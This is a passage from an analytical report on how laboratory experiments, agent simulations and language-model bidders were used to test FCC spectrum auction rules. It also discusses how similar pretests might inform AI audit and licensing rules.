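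Some experiments compared auction rules. According to McAfee and colleagues, most of the economists involved at first wanted to sell the licenses one after another. Experimenters at Caltech compared such sales with simultaneous auctions and with auctions that accepted bids on combinations of licenses, and the simultaneous format did better than the sequential one. Theorists had also argued for simultaneous auctions, for example because any order of sale helps some companies at the expense of others. The experiments therefore probably strengthened the case for the simultaneous design more than they originated it.

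The experiments also helped persuade officials that the design was practical. A simultaneous auction needs computers to accept bids on many licenses, check every bidder's activity and announce prices before the next round. The FCC had never run an auction, and officials could reasonably have doubted that bidders would cope. A laboratory auction with volunteers at networked computers reduced that doubt because anyone could watch it work. But it could not show that senior managers would use the system well with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

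The experimenters also had to check the software that the FCC's contractor had written. They could not inspect the code, so they had people bid and compared the computer's results with what the rules required. Cybernomics' later *Plan and Procedures for the Experimental Testing of the FCC Package Bidding System* proposed paying bidders according to how well they did against one another, which would give them a reason to exploit weaknesses in the rules. It also proposed a bounty for every software error they found.

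Unlike the Medicare study, this kind of test aims to find faults, so a single participant who breaks the system is informative, and the sample doesn't need to resemble real bidders. A false alarm does little harm, because programmers can check whether the fault is real. Researchers could run much the same test on an AI incident-reporting system or a licensing portal, paying participants to get an unsafe model past it.

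When the first auction opened in July 1994, experimenters also stood by as backup auctioneers in case the system failed. By then they had watched many auctions of this type and knew what normal bidding looked like, which few people at the FCC could have known.

### Bids on packages

Package bidding removes the exposure problem by letting a company bid on a combination of licenses and win either all of them or none. In the earlier example, the bidder could offer up to $3 for the pair without risking winning only one license.

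But package bids can make it hard for small bidders to beat a large one. Suppose a national company bids $30 for three licenses, and three local companies value one license each at $12. The local companies should win, since their values add up to $36. If each is bidding $7, their bids total $21, and none of them can close the gap alone, because raising one bid to $12 brings the total to only $26. Each would also prefer the others to pay more, because if two of them raise their bids to $12, the total reaches $31 and the third wins without raising its own. If they all wait for one another, the national company wins. Economists call this the threshold problem.

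Which of the two problems does more damage depends on the bidders, so the FCC could not decide from theory alone whether to allow package bids. It asked Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and John Ledyard to investigate. Their 2006 report, *An Experimental Comparison of the FCC's Combinatorial and Non-Combinatorial Simultaneous Multiple Round Auctions*, describes 64 laboratory sessions with eight bidders and 12 licenses. The main variable was the strength of the complementarities, meaning how much more licenses were worth together than apart. For a large bidder that won all six licenses it wanted, the set was worth 100% more than the sum of the licenses' separate values with strong complementarities and 5% more with weak ones.

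Package bidding raised efficiency when complementarities were strong and lowered it when they were weak or absent. Goeree and his coauthors suspected that the drop in efficiency came from the FCC's rule allowing each bidder only one winning bid. Under that rule, a company that wanted several unrelated licenses had to guess which combination to bid on.

The result shows how much a ranking of rules can depend on the values that experimenters assign. A sponsor could have gotten the ranking it wanted by asking for only strong complementarities, which favored package bidding, or only weak ones. Testing both was good practice, but the FCC still had to judge which case was closer to its own auction, which only the bidders knew and had reasons not to reveal.

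The 2006 report also measures efficiency more strictly than most experiments do. The usual measure, a simple share of the maximum, flatters auctions in which even a random allocation would do fairly well. Goeree and his coauthors therefore used

(S − R) / (M − R),

where S is the value achieved, M the maximum and R the average value of a random allocation. If the maximum is 100, a random allocation achieves 60 and the auction achieves 90, the usual measure gives 90% and the stricter one 75%.

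### Flexible packages against fixed ones

The FCC next needed to know whether bidders should be free to make up their own packages or have to choose from a short official list. *An Experimental Comparison of Flexible and Tiered Package Bidding* (Goeree, Holt and Ledyard, 2007) compared the two approaches in auctions with 18 licenses and seven bidders. One "national" bidder could win up to 12 licenses, and six "regional" bidders with partly overlapping interests wanted up to four each. Each license was worth 20(k − 1)% more to a bidder that won k licenses than it was on its own, so winning four raised the value of each by 60% and winning 12 raised it by 220%.

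In the tiered version, the official list contained one national package of 12 licenses and three non-overlapping regional packages of four. This makes the winner easy to work out. In each region, the auctioneer compares the best package bid with the sum of the best bids on single licenses and keeps the larger. If these come to $45, $50 and $38, a national bid has to beat their total of $133 to win. With flexible packages, there can be so many possible combinations that a computer may not find the best one in reasonable time, and bidders may not understand why they lost.

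The experimenters ran five sessions for each condition, with six paid auctions per session. The participants were experienced Caltech volunteers who earned $36 on average. The two tiered conditions used different regional packages. In each, the packages suited only half of the regional bidders, because a real regulator would not correctly guess what every bidder wanted.

The table gives the averages from Goeree and colleagues' 2007 report. Efficiency is the ordinary measure, and both efficiency and revenue are shares of the highest possible value.

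| Auction format | Efficiency | Revenue | Unsold licenses, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No packages | 85.1% | 65.6% | 2.1 |
| Flexible packages | 89.7% | 70.8% | 1.0 |
| Tiered packages, first list | 94.0% | 76.5% | almost none |
| Tiered packages, second list | 92.9% | 77.9% | almost none |

The exposure problem was severe in the auction without packages. In four auctions where the national bidder should have won 12, 12, 12 and 11 licenses, it won 7, 2, 5 and 1. It also lost money on average in every set of sessions. Goeree and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the values partly to create a serious exposure problem, so the size of this effect is weak evidence about real auctions.

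The threshold problem was worse with flexible packages than with tiered ones, although the researchers had expected flexibility to help. Regional bidders created packages that overlapped, and two bids that include the same license can't both win. In the rounds when the national bidder was winning nothing, regional bidders using flexible packages covered all 12 contested licenses only 10% of the time. With tiered packages, they covered 11 or 12 of them more than 95% of the time. In one flexible auction, the national bidder held all 12 licenses in 20 of the 23 rounds and won them, although the best allocation gave it none.

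Goeree and colleagues pooled the ten tiered sessions and matched each with a flexible session that used the same values. There were only five flexible sessions, so each was counted twice and the ten differences are not independent. Their p-value of 0.03 for efficiency therefore probably overstates the evidence. The revenue result is firmer, because the tiered auction raised more in all ten comparisons. The efficiency advantage of flexible packages over no packages was not statistically significant.

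The ranking also depends on two assumptions agreed with FCC staff: that at least one bidder would want a national package, and that the FCC could draw up packages that suited at least some bidders. Goeree and colleagues warn that a list of packages that matched nobody's plans would bring back the exposure problem for everyone.

### The 2008 auction

The FCC used tiered packages in its 700 MHz auction, which began in January 2008, eight months after the report. This is the clearest case in which a laboratory result changed the rules of a spectrum auction. The experimenters had expected the other format to do better, so the experiment probably did more than confirm what everyone already thought.

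The auction raised $19.12 billion, but this is very little evidence for package bidding because the FCC allowed packages for only one block of 12 licenses, out of more than a thousand on sale, and bidders made few package bids even there. The companies may have seen little risk of ending up with an incomplete network, or the official packages may not have suited them. The results of the sale can't show which explanation is right, and nobody ran the same auction without packages for comparison.

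Officials had the experiment in time to use it, which was an improvement on the Medicare case. But the evidence afterward was worse than in that case, because the auction did not properly test the experiment's main finding.

### Faults that testing can find and faults it can miss

Some faults appear only when someone works through a rule step by step. Suppose one company leads with a bid of $30 for licenses A, B and C, and three others have each bid $29 for a different pair. Goeree and colleagues show that the software would price each license at $10. With a minimum increase of $3 per license, a new bid on a pair must be at least $26. The three companies can therefore repeat their losing bids of $29 forever, so the auction never ends. The solution is to raise the minimum increase whenever a round brings new bids but no new revenue.

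The 2007 experiment could not have revealed a fault related to license size, because every license in it counted as one unit. When a package bid is winning, the tiered auction divides the shortfall in the competing bids among the licenses in the package, so that other bidders can see how much more they need to offer. Suppose a package bid of $100 beats single bids of $70 for a large license and $10 for a small one, which leaves a shortfall of $20. Equal division sets the prices at $80 and $20, so the small license doubles in price. If the large license covers nine times as many people, dividing by size sets the prices at $88 and $12. A local company that values the small license at $15 could then stay in the auction, but it could not under equal division.

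Goeree and colleagues noticed the problem by reasoning. They divided the shortfall equally in the laboratory, and advised the FCC to divide it according to license size in a real auction. They advised against dividing it in proportion to the bids, because that would give bidders a reason to bid low.

The FCC had already run into a similar issue in 1994, when the activity rule in its first auction counted licenses regardless of their size. According to McAfee and colleagues, the FCC afterward switched to units based on the amount of spectrum and the population of the area. Otherwise a company could have kept its right to bid on large licenses by bidding on the same number of small ones. Experimenters simplify to make results easier to interpret, but simplifying can hide this kind of fault. For example, a pretest of AI audits in which every simulated model was equally dangerous would not reveal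 that a rule made auditors spend their time on harmless models.

Other faults came from bidders who used bids to communicate. In 1997 the FCC moved to fine Mercury PCS $650,000 for putting code numbers in the last digits of its bids. A bidder could use such digits to identify a market where it would retaliate if a rival kept bidding against it. Bidders also made sudden large increases to scare off rivals, and "parked" on licenses they did not want in order to stay active. David Porter and Vernon Smith reviewed these tactics after 12 years of auctions. According to Giberson's summary in *FCC Auction Design*, they concluded that the behavior may have surprised the FCC and some economists, but experimenters had seen it many times.

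### Who deserves the credit

Smith complained that the FCC and its advisers ignored experimenters. In the review that Giberson summarizes, Porter and Smith criticize the agency for responding to bidders' tactics with new, untested rules, and they call for laboratory tests of any redesign. The criticism of untested rules seems right, since each change risked a new loophole in a sale worth billions. It is less clear how much earlier attention to experiments would have helped, because experimenters had seen many kinds of behavior, and the relevant ones are easier to pick out after the auctions than before.

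Milgrom, by contrast, complained that experimenters had lost data that other economists needed to check their claims. This is a serious objection when the claims are meant to guide public policy, because a regulator can't judge an experiment from averages alone. Goeree and his coauthors did better in 2006 by putting the bids from every session in an online archive.

Theorists have received most of the public credit. Milgrom and Wilson won the 2020 Nobel Prize in economics for improving auction theory and inventing new auction formats, as UNSW's *Spectrum auction design* (2020) notes. Technology Policy Institute's *Beauty Contests to Auctions* (2024) also credits an official, quoting a description of Evan Kwerel of the FCC as the person who conceived and implemented the auctions, using many of the theorists' ideas. The theorists have a strong claim to credit for at least the activity rule.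 Plott's remedy for bidders who wait was to end the auction at random, but the FCC chose Milgrom and Wilson's activity rule instead.

But McAfee and colleagues, theorists close to the process, admit that economic analysis offered the FCC little guidance on how to sell thousands of licenses whose values depended on one another. Alvin Roth, who won a Nobel Prize for designing markets such as those that match doctors with hospitals, takes a middle view, arguing that theory, experiments and computation complement one another in practical design because theorists work with simple models and real markets depend on details. Guala (2001), in *Building economic machines*, also treats theory and experiments as parts of one engineering process. Their view seems closer to what happened than either Smith's account or the prize citation.

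Nik-Khah (2008), in *A tale of two auctions*, doubts that economists designed the market in the public interest. He used the FCC's archives to argue that company money determined how far economists took part and what they worked on. In his view, the participants boast about the results in their own accounts and leave out this commercial role.

Nobody disputes that the major bidders hired economists, and McAfee and colleagues list Milgrom, Wilson and McAfee himself among them. They reply that academic economists generally refused to defend their clients' goals against the public interest. They also note that MCI, the only major telephone company without spectrum, lobbied for a single national license, which the FCC did not adopt in the auctions for mobile phone licenses. This is some evidence that companies did not simply get what they paid for, but it comes from people whose reputations were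 at stake. It also doesn't rule out a less obvious kind of influence, in which a company asks nobody to be dishonest but finds an economist who already favors the rule that suits it. Nik-Khah gives stronger evidence that companies influenced the design than that a design free of their influence would have worked better.

The auctions' success is also less certain than their revenue suggests. In the same week as the first paging auction, the FCC sold 594 local licenses for interactive video in an ordinary auction with spoken bids and raised $214 million, so bidders spent heavily even without the new format. McAfee and colleagues point out that high revenue doesn't prove that licenses went to the companies that could make the most of them.

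The experiments seem to deserve modest credit for the 1994 rules and more for the fact that the auctions ran. Without them, theorists and FCC staff would probably still have arrived at a simultaneous auction with an activity rule, but it is less likely that the agency would have trusted such an auction and had reliable software for it within a year of the law. The experiments deserve most of the credit for the 2008 package rules, but bidders used those rules too little to show whether they were an improvement.

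## Simulations with programmed participants

The Medicare experiment had at most 16 bidders in a session, and the package-bidding experiments had seven or eight. The FCC's next major design was far too large for such tests. Its incentive auction of 2016–17, which bought spectrum from television stations and sold it to mobile carriers, took 13 months and drew 1,030 stations. In *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*, Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues note that a realistic experiment on this scale would be very hard to run. The FCC has also used the design only once, so there is only one real auction to study. They therefore simulated the auction, with programmed participants in place of the station owners. Researchers can use simulations instead of laboratory experiments when a test needs more participants, rounds or repetitions than they can pay for.

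### How the incentive auction worked

Mobile carriers need large, unbroken blocks of spectrum. In an ordinary market, any station broadcasting inside a block could hold out for an exorbitant price. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues describe in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design* how Congress avoided this problem in 2012. It guaranteed stations their coverage but allowed their channels to be changed. The FCC could then pay willing stations to stop broadcasting and move the others into the remaining channels.

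The FCC bought out stations through a "reverse" auction, in which prices fall. Suppose two neighboring stations would interfere with each other and only one channel is left. Staying on the air is worth $10 million to station A and $4 million to station B. The FCC offers both the same high price to leave and lowers it round by round. When the offer drops below $10 million, A refuses and keeps a channel. That leaves no channel for B, so the FCC stops lowering B's offer and pays it $10 million to go off the air.

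With more than a thousand stations, it is hard to compute whether one more still fits. The FCC limited its software, the feasibility checker, to a minute per attempt. If the checker found no arrangement in that time, the station's price froze even if one existed, and the FCC could overpay.

Carriers then bid for the cleared spectrum in a "forward" auction. If they offered less than the stations were due, the FCC lowered the amount of spectrum it aimed to clear and began another stage. The auction took four stages and cleared 14 channels. Carriers paid $19.8 billion and stations received $10.05 billion.

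### The paired method

Newman and colleagues' method has six steps:

1. Build a simulator of the auction.
2. Write a model of the bidders, covering both what they value and how they bid.
3. Set a probability distribution over the model's parameters.
4. Draw many scenarios from that distribution.
5. Run every scenario under the original rules and again with one rule changed.
6. Compare the two outcomes within each scenario, using measures chosen in advance.

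The pairing in step five matters because scenarios differ greatly. Suppose a rule change raises costs by 20% in every scenario, from $10 billion to $12 billion in a cheap one and from $20 billion to $24 billion in an expensive one. A researcher who ran the new rule only on the cheap scenario and the old rule only on the expensive one would conclude that the change saves money. Running both rules on both scenarios gives a new-to-old cost ratio of 1.2 each time.

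For most comparisons, Newman and colleagues drew 50 scenarios and measured the cost to the FCC and the "value loss", the total value of broadcasting that the auction removed. They used value loss instead of value preserved because many stations are easy to place under any rules, and counting their value would make every design look almost perfectly efficient.

Simulated stations accept an offer to leave the air as long as it exceeds what broadcasting is worth to them. This assumption is unusually safe for the owner of a single station who can only stay or leave, because accepting less than the station is worth can only lead to a loss, and refusing more than it is worth forgoes a profit.

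The assumption is weaker in two situations. First, stations in the UHF band, which the FCC was clearing, could also take a smaller payment to move to the less desirable VHF band, and nobody has worked out an equilibrium for that version of the auction. Only 13% of bids to move into the upper part of the VHF band and 52% of bids to move into the lower part succeeded, so some owners may have had reason to bid less straightforwardly. Second, owners of several stations could hold some back to raise the price of the rest, and the simulations leave this out.

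Newman and colleagues used two models of what stations are worth. The market-data model, by the economist Ulrich Doraszelski and three coauthors, estimates a station's value as a business and the value of its license and tower from sources such as advertising revenue and past sales, then takes the larger of the two. Newman and colleagues built the bid-data model from the bids the FCC released two years after the auction. It multiplies the population a station reaches by a dollar amount per person, drawn at random from a distribution fitted to those bids.

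### What the simulations found

The table gives average ratios from Newman and colleagues for simulations that included the VHF band. A ratio above 1 means the first design in the row did worse than the second.

| Comparison | Cost, market-data model | Cost, bid-data model | Value loss, market-data model | Value loss, bid-data model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UHF only, against UHF and VHF | 1.23 | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
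| Four stages, against one stage at the final target | 1.50 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Equal opening prices, against the FCC's prices | nearly 1.50 | 0.88 | about 1.25 | 0.94 |

Including VHF stations made the auction much harder to explain to owners, but it appears to have been worth it. In the bid-data model, Newman and colleagues found that including them saved 14% to 26% of the cost, depending on how much they assumed a UHF station would value a VHF channel.

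The results also suggest that the several years spent developing the custom feasibility checker were worthwhile. With the best off-the-shelf software in its place, the auction's cost and value loss were both 1.22 to 1.45 times as high on average, depending on the value model and the bands included. The custom checker beat every alternative in every simulation. Giving it more computing time changed the results by only about 1%, so improving it further would have helped little.

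Finding the clearing target by trial and error worsened the results, because a station that refuses an offer during an overambitious stage keeps its right to a channel in all later stages, even if a different set of stations would then fit better. Without the VHF band, the penalty for running four stages instead of one was only about 5% to 10%. It fell to about 1% in one set of simulations that let some stations remain in the spectrum being sold, although the single-stage auctions then delivered cleaner spectrum.

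Newman and colleagues propose holding the forward auction first and stopping the reverse auction as soon as its cost exceeds what carriers have offered. In the real auction, the FCC's first stage of buying lasted a month and ended with $86 billion owed to stations, but carriers then bid $23 billion. The cost had passed $50 billion after the first round, so the FCC would have stopped at that point under the proposed rule. In simulations without VHF, the rule came within about 1% of an auction that started at the right target. There is less evidence for the rule than for the checker, because the researchers had only four real observations of what carriers would pay.

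### The result that changed sign

The pricing result is the most important one for anyone who wants to use this method. The FCC did not offer every station the same opening price. It set each price in proportion to

√(population reached × interference links),

where the second term measures how much a station gets in the way of others. A station with a quarter of another's population and the same interference was therefore offered half as much. The aim was to avoid overpaying small stations that would probably have accepted less. A coalition of their owners fought the rule.

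In the earlier example, suppose A reaches four times as many people as B, so B's offer is always half of A's. A refuses when its offer drops below $10 million, and B's price freezes at $5 million, which saves the FCC $5 million compared with equal prices. But if B is worth $6 million to its owner, B refuses first, when A's offer is $12 million. The FCC then has to buy out A, the more valuable station, for $12 million, when equal prices would have let it buy out B for $10 million.

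Whether the discount saves money therefore depends on how often a small station is worth more than its population suggests. Equal prices raised the cost by nearly 50% in the market-data model but cut it by 12% in the bid-data model. Results also varied within the market-data model, where dropping population from the formula while keeping interference raised costs by 24% with the VHF band and cut them by 7% without it.

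Even ten thousand runs would not have resolved the contradiction, though they would have estimated both figures more precisely. Pairing removes the noise that comes from comparing different scenarios, but it does not remove an error in the value model, which affects every scenario.

The bid-data model probably deserves more trust. In the real auction, 930 UHF stations took part. The bid-data model predicted 877 on average, and the market-data model predicted 1,416. The market-data model also made the FCC's costs so low that the simulated auctions usually succeeded at the first target, whereas the real one needed four stages. Newman and colleagues had to halve the carriers' payments in that model before they could test early stopping. But the bid-data model's fit is not independent evidence of its accuracy, because the model was built from the same auction's bids.

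For the same reason, nobody could have used the bid-data model in a pretest. A researcher pretesting the pricing rule with something like the market-data model could have concluded that the FCC's prices would save about a third compared with equal prices. The better evidence now suggests that the FCC's prices raised the cost.

### What the FCC simulated beforehand

Newman and colleagues' study came after the auction, so it is an evaluation rather than a pretest. The FCC ran its own simulations while designing the rules, but most remain unpublished.

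One set that the FCC did release shows that a simulation can be useful even when its scope is narrow. *Incentive Auction Task Force Releases Initial Clearing Target Optimization Simulations* (2015) gives a starting target of 84 MHz if 40% to 50% of stations took part, 114 MHz if 50% to 60% did, and 126 MHz if 60% to 70% did. These simulations included no assumptions about winning bids or carriers' payments, which made them easier to defend. The real auction opened at 126 MHz and closed at 84 MHz because carriers would not pay enough, and the simulations could not have predicted that drop.

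The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) objected that the FCC had simulated a different interference standard from the one it had proposed, according to Next TV's *NAB: FCC Spectrum Scenarios Raise More Questions Than Answers*. In a July letter, NAB (2015) added that partial results made the exercise hard to review.

Outsiders also used simulations. In 2015 Peter Cramton, who had earlier criticized the Medicare auction, and three coauthors used them to argue for changes, including one to the pricing rule. They based station values partly on discussions with broadcasters and did not publish the model. They may have been right, but when the sign of a result depends on the value model, nobody can judge it without seeing that model. A regulator that accepts simulations as evidence should require the code and the behavioral assumptions along with the results.

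Researchers can also check part of a large simulation in the laboratory. *A Computational and Experimental Examination of the FCC Incentive Auction* (Gantner, 2020) compares the forward auction with the FCC's older simultaneous format, using both programmed bidders and human participants. The new format was faster in the simulations, but it lowered efficiency and revenue both there and in the laboratory. Such agreement is reassuring because people in a laboratory don't share the programmer's assumptions about how to bid.

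### Fitting participants to people

Researchers can also fit the programmed participants to recorded human behavior, search for the rule that works best on them, and then try that rule on real people. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. The best-known example is an experiment on how to share the proceeds of a joint investment, reported in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022).

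Four players each received coins in every round and chose how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%. One player always received ten coins, and the other three received between two and ten each, depending on the group. If the fund is split equally, a player who contributes one coin gets back only 1.6 ÷ 4 = 0.4 coins, so everyone is tempted to contribute nothing. If players instead get back their own contributions plus the 60%, the temptation disappears but the rich player's lead grows.

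Koster and colleagues trained neural networks on earlier games to predict what a person would contribute next. They modeled voting with a simple formula in which players tend to prefer the rule that pays them more relative to their starting coins. A learning algorithm then adjusted the sharing rule to win as many simulated votes as possible. Finally, new groups of people played under the resulting rule and a rival one, and voted on which to use again.

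The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares and 60.8% against returning each player's own contribution with interest. It won only 54.5% against a rule that paid players according to the fraction of their coins they had contributed, and in the most unequal groups the votes for these two rules did not reliably differ. The learned rule also paid according to that fraction, but it gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

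The researchers also trained a sharing rule in the same way on simulated players that maximized their own earnings instead of imitating people. That rule paid mostly the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. With real people, the rich player soon stopped contributing and everyone was worse off. Of 736 participants, 57.2% preferred the rule trained on players that imitated people. When all four players started with the same number of coins, the two rules did equally well, so assuming self-interest did no harm in that case.

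A later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), tested the imitation more directly. In its game, a planner hands out resources from a shared pool and players decide how much to return. The learned policy produced about 150% more surplus than the best of three hand-designed policies. It often cut off players who returned little, but usually let them back in soon afterward. The simulated players were trained on games under other policies, but their results under the new one closely matched those of 40 new groups of people. This is better evidence than a good fit to old data, because a pretest has to predict behavior under rules that nobody has yet faced.

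That success is not guaranteed elsewhere. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a paradox in which researchers need a good model of people to find a good rule, but need data on people living under that rule to build the model. One remedy is to collect new human data after each improvement to the rule. In one version of the sharing game, about seven rounds of this produced a rule that beat strong human-designed ones. Researchers could not repeat the process that many times with an AI licensing regime, as they can with a game that takes half an hour.

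They also report a case in which the simulated participants were not fitted to people. The AI Economist, a system that learned tax policy from self-interested simulated workers, arrived at tax rates above 50% for everyone and up to 80% for people on low incomes. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, practitioners do not consider rules designed this way ready for real use.

### What a simulation of AI oversight would need

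The incentive auction was in some ways easy to simulate. Its rules filled 230 pages and left little to interpretation, the data on which stations interfered were public, and cost and value loss were natural measures of success. A law that requires "adequate" safeguards would be harder to simulate, because the programmer would need a specific rule for when an auditor fails a developer and an estimate of how often an audit of a given depth finds an existing defect.

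The hardest part would be building a defensible model of behavior. In the earlier audit example, a self-interested auditor hides a defect when the regulator catches 3% of hidden defects but reports it when the regulator catches more than 5%. Two possible reforms are raising the catch rate to 6% and assigning auditors by lottery. If auditors compare expected gains and losses, both reforms make them report what they find. If they ignore any risk below 10%, only the lottery works. But if auditors respond to the higher catch rate, and search only half as hard when they no longer compete for clients, the lottery leaves half of the defects undiscovered. The ranking of the reforms depends on which description of auditors is right, just as the value of the FCC's discount depended on what stations were worth.

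Richards, Cowser and colleagues (2026) found similar sensitivity in *Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents*. They simulated governments that tax, punish and redistribute in societies of 20 members, who behave approximately like people in a trading and stealing game. The government they found that best balanced wealth and equality held 3% of society's wealth if all members behaved normally and 30.5% if a fifth of them were coordinated thieves. The right strength of AI oversight could depend just as heavily on how many developers would cheat, which nobody knows. Richards and colleagues also warn that very different models can produce the same outputs, so matching a known pattern does not show that a model is right.

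Researchers could narrow the range of plausible models by having people play developers and auditors in the laboratory and fitting programmed participants to their choices. But volunteers may not behave like executives, and there are too few leading AI developers to estimate a distribution of behavior from them. It would therefore be sensible to run every comparison under several rival models, including ones that the rule's opponents propose, and to rely only on rankings that hold in all of them. The rival models could include some from evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread.

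Regulators appear open to evidence from simulations. In *Using agent-based simulations to anticipate risks and mitigation measures in platform governance*, Van Drunen, Helberger and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 regulators about simulating changes to online platforms and concluded that simulations could usefully complement other evidence, mainly because regulators could explore such changes more independently. The interviews covered when regulators could rely on simulations but did not test whether the simulations predict correctly.

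AI developers would also have a reason to distort the data. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that people who know their behavior will train a model may change it to influence the resulting rule. A developer that expected regulators to simulate its response to fines could exaggerate how much a fine would slow it down. The laboratory players in these studies had little to gain by doing this, but a company facing years of regulation would have a lot to gain.

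## Language models as substitutes for human participants

A researcher has to specify the behavior of programmed participants by hand or fit it to records of people acting under similar rules, and nobody has such records for most proposed forms of AI oversight. A large language model doesn't need this fitting because its training data already include a great deal of writing about how people bargain, bid and cheat. If its choices resembled those of paid volunteers, a regulator could try dozens of versions of an audit rule before recruiting anyone.

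### How researchers build a simulated participant

The economist John Horton named the idea "Homo Silicus" in a 2023 paper. Horton gave language models endowments, preferences and information, as theorists do with hypothetical agents, and observed what the models chose. As Maresca (2026) recounts in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, the models' results in several classic experiments were qualitatively similar to people's.

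Researchers create each simulated participant by prompting a language model. The researcher assigns the model a role, such as one of three bidders in an auction, and a private value, such as $26 for the prize. The researcher then explains the rules and instructs the model to maximize its profit. If the game has several steps, the prompt also includes earlier prices and actions. Finally, the prompt specifies the format of the answer, for example a short plan followed by a number between two markers, so that a program can extract the bid. The program queries each bidder separately and determines who won and at what price.

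This copies the induced-value method, except that the researcher does not pay the model. Smith's conditions for a valid experiment include payments that outweigh anything else participants care about. The researcher relies instead on the model's tendency to follow instructions.

The model's written plan is weak evidence of how it arrived at its bid. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models' explanations left out features of the prompt that had systematically changed their answers.

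### Simulated bidders and human bidders

The most detailed comparison of simulated and human participants under different rules covers auctions. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; revised September 2026) tested five models in seven auction settings that experimenters had already tried on people. The GPT-4o auctions involved more than 5,000 simulated bidders and cost less than $400, while a comparable human study costs roughly $15,000.

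The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. Bidders either submit sealed bids or watch a clock price rise until only one of them remains. Bidders learn when others drop out in an open clock auction but not in a closed one. Bidders' values for the item may be independent or "affiliated", meaning they share a common part, so a bidder with a high value can expect rivals to have high values too. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder sees only a rough estimate of that value.

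For each setting, theory gives a benchmark bid b*. Shah and colleagues measure how far the actual bids b are from it with

D = 100 × (average of |b − b*|) / (average of b*).

In a first-price auction, a winner who bids their full value makes no profit, so the equilibrium bid is below the bidder's value. With three bidders and values spread evenly between $0 and $49, it is two-thirds of that value, so a bidder with a value of $30 should bid $20. A bid of $24 would be $4 too high, an error of about 24% of the average equilibrium bid of $16.33.

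The human figures are less reliable than the simulated ones. Most of the original bids are unavailable, so Shah and colleagues generated artificial human bids that fit the published summaries, such as the share of bids above value, and calculated D from them. Some of the human auctions also had five or ten bidders instead of three. For these reasons, they treat comparisons of size as only qualitative.

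GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash are large models that answer without extended reasoning. GPT-5-mini reasons at length before it answers, and Llama-3-8B is a small model with public weights. The table gives D in percent, with a dash where a model produced eight or fewer usable bids.

| Setting | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
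| First-price, independent values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |
| Second-price, affiliated values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Closed clock, affiliated values | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.7 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Open clock, affiliated values | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |

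The magnitudes did not match the human ones. Outside the common-value auctions, no model fell within the plausible human range in more than two of the five settings. Claude's error almost exactly matched the human error in the first-price auction, but was nearly twice the human error in the second-price auction with independent values.

The models also usually erred in the opposite direction from people. In that second-price auction, about 92% of people's untruthful bids were too high. Among the models' bids that missed the benchmark by more than 2%, 81% of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were too low, and only Claude's were mostly too high. In first-price auctions, however, the three large non-reasoning models tended to bid too high, as people do. Getting the direction of errors wrong could mislead a regulator more than getting their size wrong. If simulated auditors reported too many defects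 where human auditors report too few, the regulator would fix the wrong problem.

The three non-reasoning models better matched the human order of difficulty. Like people, they made larger errors in first-price than in second-price auctions and, where there were enough clock bids to compare, smaller errors in clock auctions than in sealed-bid ones. In common-value auctions, the bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and therefore to overpay, which economists call the winner's curse. For all five models, as for people, the curse was worse in the first-price version.

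Shah and colleagues summarize the agreement with a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. The five settings without a common value form ten pairs. GPT-4o put eight pairs in the same order as people and two in the opposite order, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. Claude and Gemini each scored 0.67 on the four settings for which they had enough bids.

A tau of 0.60 is weak evidence on its own, because 14 of the 120 possible rankings of five settings agree with the human one at least that well. Tau stayed positive whenever Shah and colleagues resampled the bids and redrew the human estimates, but resampling can't show whether the agreement would extend to a sixth setting. The separate comparisons are more convincing. The first-price auction was harder for all three models, and the gap for people is more than fourfold. Small gaps are less reliable. GPT-4o's ranking of the two second-price auctions without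 a common value matched the human one at only one of three temperatures, which control how random the model's output is.

### Using the bidders to choose a design

Shah and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict the effect of a design change. People bid more truthfully in a sealed second-price auction if the instructions describe the bid as the point at which they would drop out of a rising clock. The same description cut GPT-4o's error from 11.8% to 6.2% and Claude's from 8.1% to 7.1%, but it raised Gemini's from 5.0% to 9.3%. Shah and colleagues expected no gain for Gemini because it was already bidding close to truthfully, but that doesn't explain why its error nearly doubled. A designer who consulted only Gemini would have rejected a change that helps people bid truthfully, which supports Shah and colleagues' advice to trust an ordering only when several models agree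 on it.

In a simulated online marketplace, the winner of an auction with a fixed closing time made its decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 runs. This happened in 2 of 30 runs when a late bid could extend the auction. Bidders showed the same contrast between eBay, which had fixed closing times, and Amazon's early auction site, which extended them.

However, GPT-4o did not learn from experience. Its average error stayed about the same over 15 repeated auctions, even though the prompt included the earlier results. In the Medicare experiment, by contrast, the share of minimum bids at Caltech roughly doubled from the first run to the second. Simulated bidders that don't learn might have made the Medicare auction rules look safer than they were.

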